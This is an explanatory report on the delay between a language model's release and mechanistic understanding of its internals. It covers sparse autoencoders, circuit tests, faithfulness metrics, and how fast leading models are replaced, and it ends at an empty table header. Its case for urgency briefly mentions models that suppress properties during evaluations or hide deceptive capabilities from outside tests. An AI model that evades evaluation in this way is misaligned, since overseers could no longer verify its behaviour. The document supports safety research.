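# How long it takes to understand a language model's internals after its release

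## Measuring the time from release to understanding

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Most of its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. Its developers can inspect all of these numbers but generally cannot use them to explain why the model gives one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to supply such explanations by working out what a network's internal parts compute. This work is slow, and researchers have studied some networks for years after release, while newer models overtake the most capable ones within months or weeks. Measuring how long understanding takes, and whether it ever arrives while a model still matters, first requires defining what a model's internals are, what an explanation of them looks like, and when the model counts as understood.

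### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The model converts the revised list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and uses those probabilities to choose the next token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as transformers, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

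A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the values the network computes while processing a particular text, so they change with the input.

Each layer works in two stages. First, several attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is and copies over a transformed version of the information there. Then the feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a simple non-linear function to each entry (the original design set negative values to zero) and multiplies by another matrix to return the list to its original length.

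Both stages add their output to the existing list and overwrite nothing. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024),

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. The additions are a great help to anyone studying the network. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, point out, one can write the state at any layer as the starting list plus one contribution from each component, and then examine the contributions separately. (A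 rescaling step called normalisation complicates this slightly.)

For an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, all of this is open to inspection. Anyone can also run the model to get its output probabilities, but running it doesn't explain why it produced them. A single weight has no fixed meaning, because its effect depends on what earlier components have added to the stream for that input and on which neurons the non-linear step has silenced. No programmer chose the weight for a purpose, either. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats a saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, as with a plant, but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may compute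 them in radically different ways, so observing the outputs isn't enough to show how a model works.

### Neurons, features and superposition

The neuron is the obvious thing to study. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron that is strongly active whenever the current token is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise. Forcing its value up or down pushes the output towards or away from blue things. A researcher could label that neuron and move on to the next. Some neurons behave like this, but most of those that Anthropic's researchers first examined in language models did not, and Amodei calls them "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". A neuron that appears to respond to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. No short label would describe a neuron that is active on "blue", on Korean surnames and on closing brackets, for example.

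Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or the upcoming output that the network represents internally, whether in one neuron or many. They usually treat a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across many neurons. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

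According to the superposition hypothesis, a network spreads features over neurons because it stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. In a toy case with two dimensions, for example, three features can have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which lie 120 degrees apart.

- If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A rule that ignores negative readings recovers the right answer.
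- If the first two are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. Both still register, at half strength.
- If all three are present, they cancel to zero and the information is gone.

Three features can fit into two dimensions if few of them occur at once. But all three change the first coordinate, so anyone watching only that coordinate would call it polysemantic. Real models have thousands of dimensions, with room for a great many directions nearly at right angles to each other.

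Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Finding polysemantic neurons is not enough to prove it, because they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature (Lecomte et al., 2024, cited in Barez et al.).

The standard instrument for pulling features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. An encoder $E$ turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z = E(h)$, most of whose entries should be zero, and a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild $h$ from it. In the basic version, training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

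$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises activity in the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the activations are 4,096 numbers long and the dictionary is eight times that size, there are 32,768 possible features. One common variant keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each input, often with $k$ between 32 and 150.

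This training doesn't label the features, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a description. The features they find depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have a single feature for the word "bank", while a larger one has separate features for investment banks and river banks.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, while a transcoder describes a step of computation. The transcoder is a second network that uses sparse features to imitate one of the model's feed-forward layers, from input to output. A transcoder feature might detect "Dallas" in the layer's input and add "Texas" to its output. Both tools fail to reproduce some of the activations or computation. This missing part is called the reconstruction error, and a description of the features leaves it out.

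### Circuits and the experiments that test them

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

Barez and colleagues use a smaller circuit as a running example. It continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting C after A B C A B. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the final B, a head in a later layer, which researchers call an induction head, uses that information to find the position of C, copies from it, and raises the probability that C comes next.

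A plausible explanation like this can be wrong, because a component may carry information that the rest of the model never uses. The basic test is therefore to intervene on the model. In an ablation, researchers remove a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measure how the model's output changes. If the account of the repeated sequence is right, ablating the early head should leave the induction head with nothing to match, and the probability of C should fall.

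Activation patching is more selective. Researchers replace a component's activation with the value it had during a different run, usually on a prompt that differs in one respect. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the substituted activation and $M$ is some numerical measure of the output. Take the Dallas question again, with invented numbers. In the ordinary run the model's score for "Austin" exceeds its score for "Tallahassee" by 4. Researchers then rerun the prompt, but give the supposed "state" component the activation it had when the question named Miami. If the margin drops to 1, the effect is 3, which is decent evidence that the component carries the identity of the state. If the margin stays at 4, the account is in trouble, though not necessarily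 dead: other components may do the same job in parallel, and then removing one changes little. For this reason researchers also run the converse test, in which they disrupt everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. There are stricter formal tests of an explanation, but most of them elaborate on these interventions.

### Delay and its four milestones

Delay, then, is the time from a model's public release to a stated milestone in understanding its internals:

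$$D = t_{\text{milestone}} - t_{\text{release}}$$

The release date is the first day the public can use the model, by download or through a service. The milestone date is the day the tool or finding becomes public. If a developer publishes an analysis together with its model, the delay is zero. Work that a company keeps private has no milestone date, so $D$ measures public understanding.

The answer depends heavily on the milestone. There are four, in rising order of difficulty:

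1. First tools: instruments for reading this particular model's internals are publicly available, for example a set of SAEs for its layers.
2. First explained behaviour: researchers have traced one behaviour to specific components and confirmed the account by intervention.
3. Catalogue of parts: most components of the model have a tested description.
4. Whole-model account: a description of the parts and their interactions predicts the model's behaviour in general.

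The steps may happen out of order. Ablation and patching require only the weights, so someone may explain a behaviour before anyone has published a dictionary of features for that model. The steps also differ greatly in size. Explaining a first behaviour requires success on only one narrow task, but a catalogue of parts has to cover most of the network. Even a full catalogue might not be enough to understand how the parts work together.

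### When the milestone has not arrived

A hypothetical model comes out on 1 March 2023. Its first public tools appear 6 months later, on 1 September 2023, and its first explained behaviour 15 months after release, on 1 June 2024. By 1 October 2026 nobody has produced a catalogue of its parts, so the delay to that milestone is unknown but more than 43 months.

If a milestone has not been reached, the years elapsed since release are only a lower bound on the delay. Statisticians call this right-censoring. The standard example is a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that those patients survived at least as long as they were observed.

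Leaving out models that have not yet reached a milestone makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose that three of five models reached a milestone after 1, 2 and 3 years, and the other two have not reached it after 4 and 6 years. The average for the three that reached it is 2 years. For all five, the average is at least 3.2 years and the median is 3 years, because the two unfinished models have already taken longer than that.

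Comparing old and new models using only those that have reached a milestone will also make the delay appear to shrink, even if nothing has changed. Any model released in January 2026 that had reached the milestone by October of that year took at most about nine months, whatever the typical delay, while older models had time to take longer.

A lower bound also does not show why a milestone has not been reached. Researchers may have tried and failed for six years, or they may have moved on to a newer model after one year. The elapsed time is the same in both cases, so a long wait can result from neglect as well as difficulty.

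### The interpretability gap, and why the delay matters

Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" to mean the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They argue that it exists because methods of explanation have lagged behind capabilities, and that it widens as capabilities grow faster than the tools can scale. The delay after a model's release is a narrower quantity, but it can be measured in time. The delay could shrink while the gap grows, if each new model gets its first tools sooner than the last one did but can do far more.

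The people who want a figure in years are mostly those who think there is a deadline. In April 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also argued that a lead of one or two years over rival countries could determine whether the diagnostic tools work in time. On those assumptions, a difference of a year or two in how long it takes to understand a model matters a good deal.

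The deadline stems from a doubt about testing models from the outside. *Position* (2026), a paper on what safety tests can verify for regulators, argues that a model that suppresses a property during an evaluation can behave the same way as a model without it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) questions whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that checking models for unwanted aims was starting to get really hard and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*).

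Some researchers expect people's understanding of models to decline. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interviewee at a frontier laboratory lists milestones in this decline: people cannot understand at all how a model works, the model no longer reasons in readable text, and finally the model achieves things that it could not explain to a human even if it tried.

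Some of these delays may matter little in practice. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested, and they report an argument that partial understanding, combined with robust safeguards on behaviour, may already be enough for ordinary AI services. If that is right, the time to the first tools and the first explained behaviour matters, but an account of the whole model could arrive decades late, or never, without much harm. If models can hide important properties from every outside test, explaining a few behaviours will not be enough, and the time to the later milestones matters more.

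## What would count as understanding a network

Every milestone except the arrival of the first tools depends on a judgement that some explanation is good enough. Researchers have proposed several tests for this, but they measure different things, and an explanation can easily pass one and fail another.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The most common test is to ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and compare what remains with the intact model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The heads help it complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John". Performance here means the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Write $F(M)$ for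 the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit alone. The circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Someone who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness criterion: for every set of components $K$ in the circuit,

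$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should get worse together when they lose the same parts. If $K$ is the sub-circuit that the researcher found, the proposed circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other copy.

This happens in practice, because GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, but a deliberate search for damaging sets produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Judged on faithfulness alone, it looked at least as good as the 26-head circuit, with a gap of only 0.1, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

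Minimality guards against the opposite mistake, since the whole model is trivially a faithful and complete circuit. For each component $v$ there must be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because a part with a backup looks useless until the backup is gone. All 26 heads passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. Other published circuits have more slack: *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports two that could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

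### One circuit, three scores

Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Take an invented model that answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Three components add to the margin by which "yes" beats "no":

| Component | When the answer is "yes" | When the answer is "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| B | +2 | +2 | +2 |
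| C | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Full model | +6 | −4 | +1 |

A researcher claims that A is the circuit, and tests this on a "yes" question by ablating B and C.

- Setting B and C to zero leaves a margin of 3, which is 50% of the model's 6.
- Setting them to their averages leaves 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, or 67%.
- Giving them their values from a "no" question leaves 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, or 33%.

The circuit hasn't changed. B is biased towards "yes" whatever the question, and only zero ablation removes that bias. C carries information about the answer. Averaging weakens that information, and substituting the "no" values reverses it.

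One remedy is to subtract the score of an empty circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the margin, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. In the example, the empty circuit's margin is 0, 1 or −4, depending on the method, and the three scores become 50%, 60% and 60%. That is much closer, but the example is an easy one, because its components simply add up. In a real network, later components react to changes in earlier ones.

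In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the method on the GPT-2 circuit by ablating connections instead of whole components, substituting activations from other prompts instead of averages, and ablating at every token position. The original method had given a score of 87%, but some of the alternatives gave more than 100% (the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does) or less than 0% (it favours the wrong name). Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the individual prompts.

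Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, a circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, whereas if activations are replaced with their averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose between the names. They checked this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. Three automatic search methods recovered these circuits perfectly, provided that the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. This is fairly good news for circuit research, because it suggests that the scores are meaningful, though only for a stated method.

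### Testing what the parts compute

Faithfulness shows which parts matter, but a circuit can get full marks with every part mislabelled. Causal scrubbing tests the labels as well. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, the researcher first writes the explanation as a small diagram of computations and matches each step to a part of the network. If the claim is that a component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its activation for an input starting with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation for one starting with 8. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every swap of this kind that the explanation permits, all in the same run. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant get activations from random inputs. The score is

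$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The researchers tested three claims about the model. Two pairs of these claims scored 88% and 84%, but all three together scored 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to be wrong. In another small model, the simple two-head account of how models continue repeated sequences scored 35%. It scored 86% after the researchers expanded it to let information flow along more paths.

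The test can't tell which of two properties a component detects if they always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out components working against the behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that the test makes explanations look bad "because they actually are unimpressive", and that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model.

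Causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose as the theoretical foundation of the field, also involves tests by swapping activations. Here researchers make swaps that *should* change the answer, and check that it changes in the predicted way. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. While the network processes 1 + 2 + 3, the researcher inserts the activation that supposedly held $S$ during 4 + 5 + 6. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If the network still answers 6, the hypothesis is wrong about that activation. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

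$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm agree}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

Someone has to think of the right algorithm first, though. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the network's actual structure.

### Replacing a part with its explanation

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders need a different test, because they are meant to cover whatever a layer does and not one behaviour. Researchers put the tool's reconstruction in place of the original activations and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Barez and colleagues give the formula for loss recovered as

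$$\text{LR} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally and 3.2 with the reconstruction. If the baseline is setting the layer to zero, which raises the loss to 7.0, the tool recovers 95%. If the baseline is the layer's average activation, which raises the loss only to 4.0, the same tool recovers 80%. So a high percentage may reflect a very damaging baseline.

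Loss recovered says nothing about whether people understand the features. A perfect copy of the activations, with no labels at all, would score 100%.

Rewriting the component by hand closes that gap. A researcher uses the explanation to write a formula for what the component should output, puts the formula in the component's place, and sees whether the model still works. Redwood Research did a partial version in the parentheses model. The claim was that one head matters only because it reports the proportion $p$ of parentheses that are open. The researchers split its output into

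$$h = \varphi(p) + r$$

where $\varphi(p)$ is their estimate and $r$ is whatever it misses, and then replaced $r$ with the remainder from some other input. The 72% score includes this substitution. Hand rewriting is demanding, since a label such as "detects surnames" doesn't specify an output value for every input. A success, however, covers only the part that the researcher rewrote.

### Predictions and proofs

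An explanation of a model should also help people predict what it will do on inputs they haven't tried. Barez and colleagues measure this utility as the probability that a person predicts the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation, minus the probability without it. If an explanation raises correct predictions from 60% to 75%, its utility is 0.15. Studies that measure this are expensive, and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may be useless to anyone else.

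Wang and colleagues made a prediction of this kind. Their circuit works by detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues had therefore used their explanation to make a correct prediction, even though it had failed the hardest completeness test. But they concede that people could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on them.

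A mathematical guarantee would be stronger than any number of successful predictions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduces a way of turning explanations into such guarantees. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers write a verifier program $V$ that takes the model's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$, with

$$V(\theta, E) \leq \text{accuracy of the model}$$

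A good explanation of a network lets researchers prove a bound close to its true accuracy with little computation. Without an explanation, the only way to prove a bound is to run the network on every input. That is feasible for a model that picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which has about 16.8 million possible inputs. It is infeasible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, because there are roughly $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts.

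So far the 2024 work covers only tasks like finding the largest of several numbers, in one-layer transformers without feed-forward layers. The main obstacle is that every approximation in the explanation leaves small errors with no pattern, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. An explanation could therefore do well in ablation tests and still give a useless bound.

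### Several explanations can pass the same test

Two explanations that contradict each other could, in principle, both pass all of these tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of networks are not identifiable in the same sense, at least in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

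One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by separately detecting "a without b" and "b without a". The intermediate steps are different, so a researcher would want to know which method the network uses.

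Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be. This search found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

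The raw counts probably overstate the disagreement. The search counted every sub-network separately, so some of the 85 circuits may differ by a single connection. And if a network contains two parallel mechanisms, two faithful circuits can both be correct, and a completeness test would require both. This doesn't resolve the disagreement over interpretations, where the same circuit supports different algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve it either, because sparsity didn't identify a single explanation in these experiments.

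Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different entities and predict the same results. This defence seems reasonable for an account of one behaviour on familiar inputs. It is weaker for an account of the whole model, because two explanations that agree on every tested input might disagree on an untested one.

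The problem may shrink in real language models, which have to do many things with the same parts. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four gates. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They suggest, among other things, stricter versions of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out.

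### Benchmarks, thresholds and milestones

MIB is an attempt to make circuit scores comparable. Mueller and colleagues fix the tasks, the substitute prompts and the models, and measure faithfulness $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. They then compute two summaries over the proportion $k$ of connections kept:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

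A circuit that omits components that favour the wrong answer may outperform the full model, for example with $f = 1.3$. That raises CPR, which rewards good performance, but worsens CMD, which measures distance from the model's actual behaviour. CMD is more relevant to understanding a model.

The benchmark also tests methods for locating a named concept inside an activation. A supervised method, for which researchers specify the concept in advance, did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. That is a problem for anyone hoping to use autoencoders to catalogue a model's parts. Methods are still improving. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition using MIB, reports gains from combining several circuit-finding methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. But a leaderboard ranks methods against each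 other and doesn't show when a model is understood.

Barez and colleagues propose judging every explanation on five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness is the agreement between the importance that a method assigns to components and the measured effect of intervening on them.
- Completeness is the share of the behaviour, or of the activations, that the explanation covers.
- Stability means that the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt.
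- Causal validity means that the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability means that people can use the explanation to predict or repair the model.

Necessity, the share of performance that the model loses without a set of components, can differ from sufficiency, the share that those components preserve alone. In the yes-or-no model, giving A its value from a "no" question reduces the margin from 6 to 0, so A is 100% necessary. By the same method, A is only 33% sufficient.

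Stability can fail badly as well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a GPT-2 circuit that an automatic method found using two-person Mary-and-John sentences. The circuit scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on a three-person version. Because 0.07 is already a poor score, the result is more a warning about that search method, at that circuit size, than about circuits in general.

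The first tools only have to be publicly available to count, although loss recovered indicates how good they are. The criteria for the other milestones are roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Milestone it could certify | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | First explained behaviour | Backup mechanisms, and what each part computes |
| Completeness and minimality | First explained behaviour, to a higher standard | What each part computes |
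| Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction | First explained behaviour; descriptions in a catalogue of parts | Rival explanations, and behaviour on other data |
| Loss recovered | Coverage of a catalogue of parts | Whether the labels are right |
| Rewriting by hand | Single entries in a catalogue of parts | How the parts work together |
| Predicting unseen inputs | First explained behaviour if the inputs are narrow; whole-model account if they are general | Whether the mechanism is the right one |
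| Compact proof | Whole-model account, in principle | Behaviour outside the inputs the proof covers |

Researchers have not agreed on a score at which a network counts as well understood. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds in their framework may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration, and Mueller and colleagues say that it is hard to know the best possible CPR or CMD in a realistic network. Wang and colleagues took 87% as support for their circuit while stressing its gaps, and Redwood Research called claims that scored between 72% and 88% reasonably but not completely accurate. The first explained behaviour is still fairly easy to date, because it requires only one behaviour and a successful intervention. The date of a catalogue of parts depends on how many components must be described and how well those descriptions must perform, so a stricter cut-off could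 move it by years.

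## How quickly models are replaced, and which ones researchers study

An 18-month delay matters more if ten better models have appeared by the end of it than if the model is still the best available. The delay therefore has to be compared with the replacement interval, which is how long a model remains the most capable one available.

### How long a model stays in front

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public record that can be used to measure how quickly models are replaced. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number for each model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

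In July 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of how long each leading model had kept its lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

A later table from Epoch AI, with releases into August 2026, gives a similar result. It also has 17 leaders after GPT-4, and going by its release dates, the 16 leads that had ended lasted a median of 48 days. The last of the 17 is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and was still ahead at the start of August. In the July analysis, Fable 5 was 0.29 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, which can create or remove a narrow lead retroactively. Globaia, a group that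 makes visualisations from Epoch's data, puts the current record at 174, more than 11 points above Fable 5's score, so at least one more model has probably taken the lead since then.

The count of 17 probably overstates the turnover. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of lead, and Claude 3 Opus scored only a third of a point higher than GPT-4. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130. The first models whose whole interval lies above that range are o1-preview and o1-mini, from September 2024. GPT-4's lead lasted 18 months by that stricter test, instead of 12.

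*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on the analysis, says the lead "changed hands" 17 times. Going by the later table, nine of those changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, a company's new model overtook one of its own, sometimes a variant of the same model. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored 0.3 points more than GPT-5. An analysis of GPT-5's internals would presumably be more relevant to GPT-5 Pro than to another company's model.

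### Three senses of "obsolete"

A model is obsolete in one sense once others overtake it in capability. According to Epoch AI's score page *Claude Opus 4.5*, that model ranked 2nd of 148 on its release in November 2025 and later fell to 61st of 240. But people may go on using a model long after it drops down the rankings. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), an audit of recent AI evaluations, likewise distinguishes between a model being superseded by a newer one in the same family and the developer retiring it or results about it becoming invalid.

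A closed model can also be replaced in a second sense, when the company withdraws it from service. Outsiders can then no longer even repeat tests of its behaviour, and only the company can still examine its internals. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from everyone, because anyone with a copy can run it. Outsiders may not notice a withdrawal, since a company may change the model behind a product name. Iacono notes that if requests sent to Claude Fable 5 triggered its safeguards, Anthropic could pass them on to Claude Opus 4.8.

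A model can also stop being representative when developers change the architecture or training of newer models. The clearest recent break came in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of training. Every model to hold the best score from o1-mini onwards has been a reasoning model. Researchers need experiments to tell whether an explanation of an older model still applies to reasoning models, because the older model's age alone isn't enough to show this.

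These three kinds of obsolescence set different deadlines. Researchers looking for a dangerous property in a model that people are using have until it is withdrawn, while those studying how current models work in general have until the design changes. The replacement interval uses the date a model is overtaken because that date is the easiest of the three to determine, but for many purposes it is the least important.

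### The models that papers on internals examine

Researchers outside the labs start late because they need open weights to study a model's internals. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. If the lead changes every seven weeks, a researcher who starts work the day the best open-weight model is released is already two or three leading models behind.

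Many papers are about far older models than that. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed research on what transformers know about syntax, such as how verbs agree with their subjects. They searched Google Scholar and the references of six earlier reviews, screened 636 articles, and kept the 337 that tested syntactic knowledge experimentally. The review had a cut-off of 31 July 2025 and recorded 3,074 results.

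BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of those results. BERT and its variants account for 58%, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) account for 62%. All four date from 2018 or 2019, so they were about six years old or more at the cut-off. BERT is also a different type of model from today's chatbots. It is bidirectional, meaning it uses the words on both sides of a gap, while causal models like GPT-2 predict each token only from the ones before it. Of the studies reviewed, 59% covered only bidirectional models and 28% covered only causal ones.

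These shares combine papers from all years, so they overstate how much the field now focuses on older models. The number of papers peaked in 2022, when BERT was about four years old, and causal models have dominated more recently. One of the studies traced subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B, an open-weight Google model, in the same year Google released it.

The review covers only research on syntax, where BERT had the advantage of being early, good and well suited to the questions. Other interpretability research may be less concentrated on one model. Graichen and colleagues also left out blog posts, although a lot of work on circuits first appears on company websites and forums.

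Not all 337 articles were about internals. Some only compared the probabilities a model gave to correct and incorrect sentences. Graichen and colleagues class 140 as mechanistic, under a broad definition that includes any investigation of internal dynamics, and report that only 19% of studies used interventions. A first explained behaviour requires an intervention, so most of these studies couldn't have reached that milestone for any model.

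### Audits of behavioural tests

Research on what models can do, rather than how they do it, also lags behind the frontier, and that lag has been measured better. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) did a similar audit for medicine alone in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. Iacono's audit is much smaller and covers a mix of fields. The three audits measure different quantities.

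| Audit | What it measures | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
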